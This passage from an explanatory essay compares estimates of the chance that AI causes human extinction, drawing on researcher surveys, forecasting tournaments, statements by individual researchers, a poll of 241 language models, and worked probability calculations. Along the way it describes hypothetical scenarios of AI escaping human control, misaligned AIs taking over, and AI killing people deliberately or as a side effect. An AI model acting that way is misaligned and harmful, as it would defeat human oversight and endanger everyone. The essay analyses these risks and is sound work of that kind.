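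The answers also depended on the wording. Another group of researchers answered a narrower question that counted only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. This suggests many of the researchers did not have a settled number in mind.

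Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked, and people who go to events on AI or existential risk are usually worried already. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Among 59 people at a February 2026 meeting for leaders in existential-risk work, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

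In a 2022 tournament, experts on various threats and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the risk of extinction alone, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the experts gave it 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in most categories of risk, the two groups did not come to agree as the organisers had hoped, despite months of argument and prizes for accuracy.

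The newest estimates come from an expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people died within five years, a lower threshold than extinction. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

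| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The second row is the relevant one because the extinction argument depends on machines that can do nearly everything. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe this large and a 3% chance of extinction, a quarter as high. If the same ratio applies to the panel's 10% for catastrophe, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 2.5%. This is a rough conversion between two different groups, but the result is far below Critch's 85%.

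Experts asked about the next few years mostly name other worries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them each chose three areas of concern for 2025 to 2030. The top two were weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and centralised power (24%). Five years is too short for the gradual route, so these answers are weak evidence of how likely the experts think it is.

### What individual researchers have said

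In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him publicly, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). He did not specify in that statement whether the AI would kill people on purpose.

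*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% in an interview, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman, a mathematician, considers such fears widely exaggerated, partly because nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without people. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden loss of control, but it matters less to the gradual route, since machines could take over mines and factories using AI that people had designed.

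Other well-known estimates are harder to interpret. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

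Christiano has given several estimates of the risk from AI, none of them specifically for extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46%, beside 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The 46% is Christiano's 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at only 20%. Fortune (2023) reported that in an interview that spring, he gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most people dead, and perhaps a 50-50 chance of "doom".

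### Asking the machines

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers.

The models' close agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 independent experts. The models learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes the survey and its results, and developers use similar methods to shape the models' answers. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters and the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

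A standard formula shows how much this matters:

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. If r were 0.5, the 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent judges (241 ÷ 121). Nobody has measured r for this question, but even if it were 0.1, the models would be equivalent to fewer than ten.

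More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Greater capability might explain the increase, or the more expensive models might only have learned more from what worried people write. The models also chose the most likely cause from four options. They chose AI that escapes control in 88% of answers and competitive pressure, the option closest to the side-effect argument, in only 10%.

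### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

The main estimates concern these events:

| Who | Event | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Extinction through gradual automation | About 2050 | None | 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | None | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
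| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | None | Over 10% |
| Williams | Extinction | About 2029 | No regulation or slowdown | 70% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction | Within 300 years of a takeover | Misaligned AIs take over | 25% |

A forecaster who sees a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance that people live on without any power should answer 2% in the tournament and 22% in the survey of researchers, because only the survey counts both outcomes. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* finds a similar gap using historical comparisons, such as how many large animals died out after people arrived and how often threatening inventions prove disastrous. Depending on how he combines them, these comparisons suggest an average chance of 0.03% to 4% that AGI causes extinction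 by 2070. They also suggest that AGI would control 16% to 26% of humanity's resources. He calls the exercise rough, and the extinction estimate rises as more weight is given to what people have done to other species.

Dates matter as much as definitions. If Hubinger's 10% a decade continued at the same rate, it would come to about 54% by 2100. But if the danger is confined to the years in which AI first overtakes people, the figure for 2100 might be barely above 10%. A conditional estimate also needs an estimate of its condition. Someone who accepted Williams's 70%, thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening, and thought it would cut the risk to 10% would get:

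0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

Greenblatt's 25% assumes a takeover, so someone who thought a takeover was 35% likely would multiply the two and get about 9%. Only part of that 9% would be side effects. RAND's researchers found that killing everyone would be very difficult but could not rule it out, and they gave no probability.

### Multiplying the premises

Another approach is to estimate the five premises and multiply. Suppose someone gives premise 1 (machines supply what people want) 95%, premise 2 (competition rewards handing over) 85%, and premise 3 (machines can do without people) 75%. Premise 4 (their growth ruins what bodies need) gets 40%, because people might keep a little land or learn to live on less. Premise 5 (nobody stops it in time) gets 25%, because almost nobody wants to die. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the chance of extinction by this route is:

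0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.061, or about 6%

Raising the probability of premise 5 to 50% doubles the overall probability to 12%, while raising premise 1 to certainty barely changes it. These figures are only illustrations, but for anyone who finds the first three premises fairly likely, the result depends mostly on the last two.

It is easy to forget the words "assumes that the earlier premises hold" and judge each premise by itself. That goes wrong when the premises share a cause. Suppose it is a coin toss whether governments can hold one another to limits on AI. If they can, each premise has a 30% chance of being true, and if they can't, each has a 90% chance. Taken separately, each premise is then 60% likely, and multiplying five 60%s gives 8%. The correct calculation treats the two worlds separately:

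0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.295 + 0.001, or about 30%

So the shared cause makes extinction nearly four times as likely as simple multiplication suggests. One premise coming true can also make another less likely. If crops started to disappear, people would be much more likely to act, so the probability of premise 5 might fall from 60% to 30% when premise 4 came true. With the other premises at 60%, the probability of extinction would then be 4%.

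The number of steps in the argument is also partly a matter of taste. Five steps at 80% each give a total of 33%, while ten give 11%. A writer can often turn five steps into ten by splitting each premise in two. Each half should then get about 89%, so that together they still come to 80%, but people tend to give each half the same figure they gave the whole.

The chain is also only one way for humanity to end. Suppose the side-effect route has an 8% chance, AI that kills deliberately 5%, a war or engineered plague 2%, and voluntary replacement 2%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is:

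1 − 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.16, or 16%

Correlation between the routes lowers the total, although correlation between the links in one chain raises the chance that they all hold. If weak governments make every route more likely, the routes tend to occur in the same futures, so the chance that at least one leads to disaster is less than 16%.

### Which premises divide people?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025, since revised) examines where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers used language models to break the guests' arguments about AI into premises and to pair each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one. In 7,526 pairs, the conclusions could not both be true. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if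 the two sides resolved every other one.

About 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about present facts, although nearly 39% of what the speakers said was about such facts. Only 11% were about values. For example, Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AIs could restrain one that fails.

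Both questions bear mainly on premise 5. Many optimists also doubt that there is any credible path to superintelligence soon, which bears on premises 1 and 3. The public debate has hardly tested premise 4. The leading arguments that Koçak and colleagues describe on either side are about AI that pursues its own goals or that its overseers can't keep up with, not about land prices or waste heat. Some optimists argue that AI won't have dangerous drives because people design it, but that doesn't address Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story, in which the machines may do exactly what their owners ask.

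The study covers only what guests on one podcast said. They are not a fair sample of informed people, and their private views may differ. Still, if values explain only a small part of the disagreement, evidence should narrow it. But the evidence that would settle the matter, such as whether a government can restrain a machine economy that no longer depends on its citizens, may come too late to use.

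### How good is the forecasters' record?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that would be about 4 percentage points a year. Ten months later, AI solved the one on the equations that describe flowing fluids.

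In the spring of 2026, the same panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours in a test before the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

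These misses are a reason to take the rapid-progress row of the panel's table more seriously. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and an expert raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 then nearly doubles, from 3.6% to 6.8%, but is still much closer to the superforecasters' estimate than to Critch's. To raise it further, the expert would have to change their mind about what happens to people once AI is that capable, and a mathematics prize doesn't provide evidence about that.

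Short-range questions also don't reveal whose long-range judgement is better. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 nearer-term indicators, so the results could not favour either side by much. Surviving a few more years would provide similarly little evidence. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%, they give humanity a 95% and a 77% chance, respectively, of surviving the next five years. Survival would raise the odds favouring the first forecaster over the second by a factor of only about 1.2.
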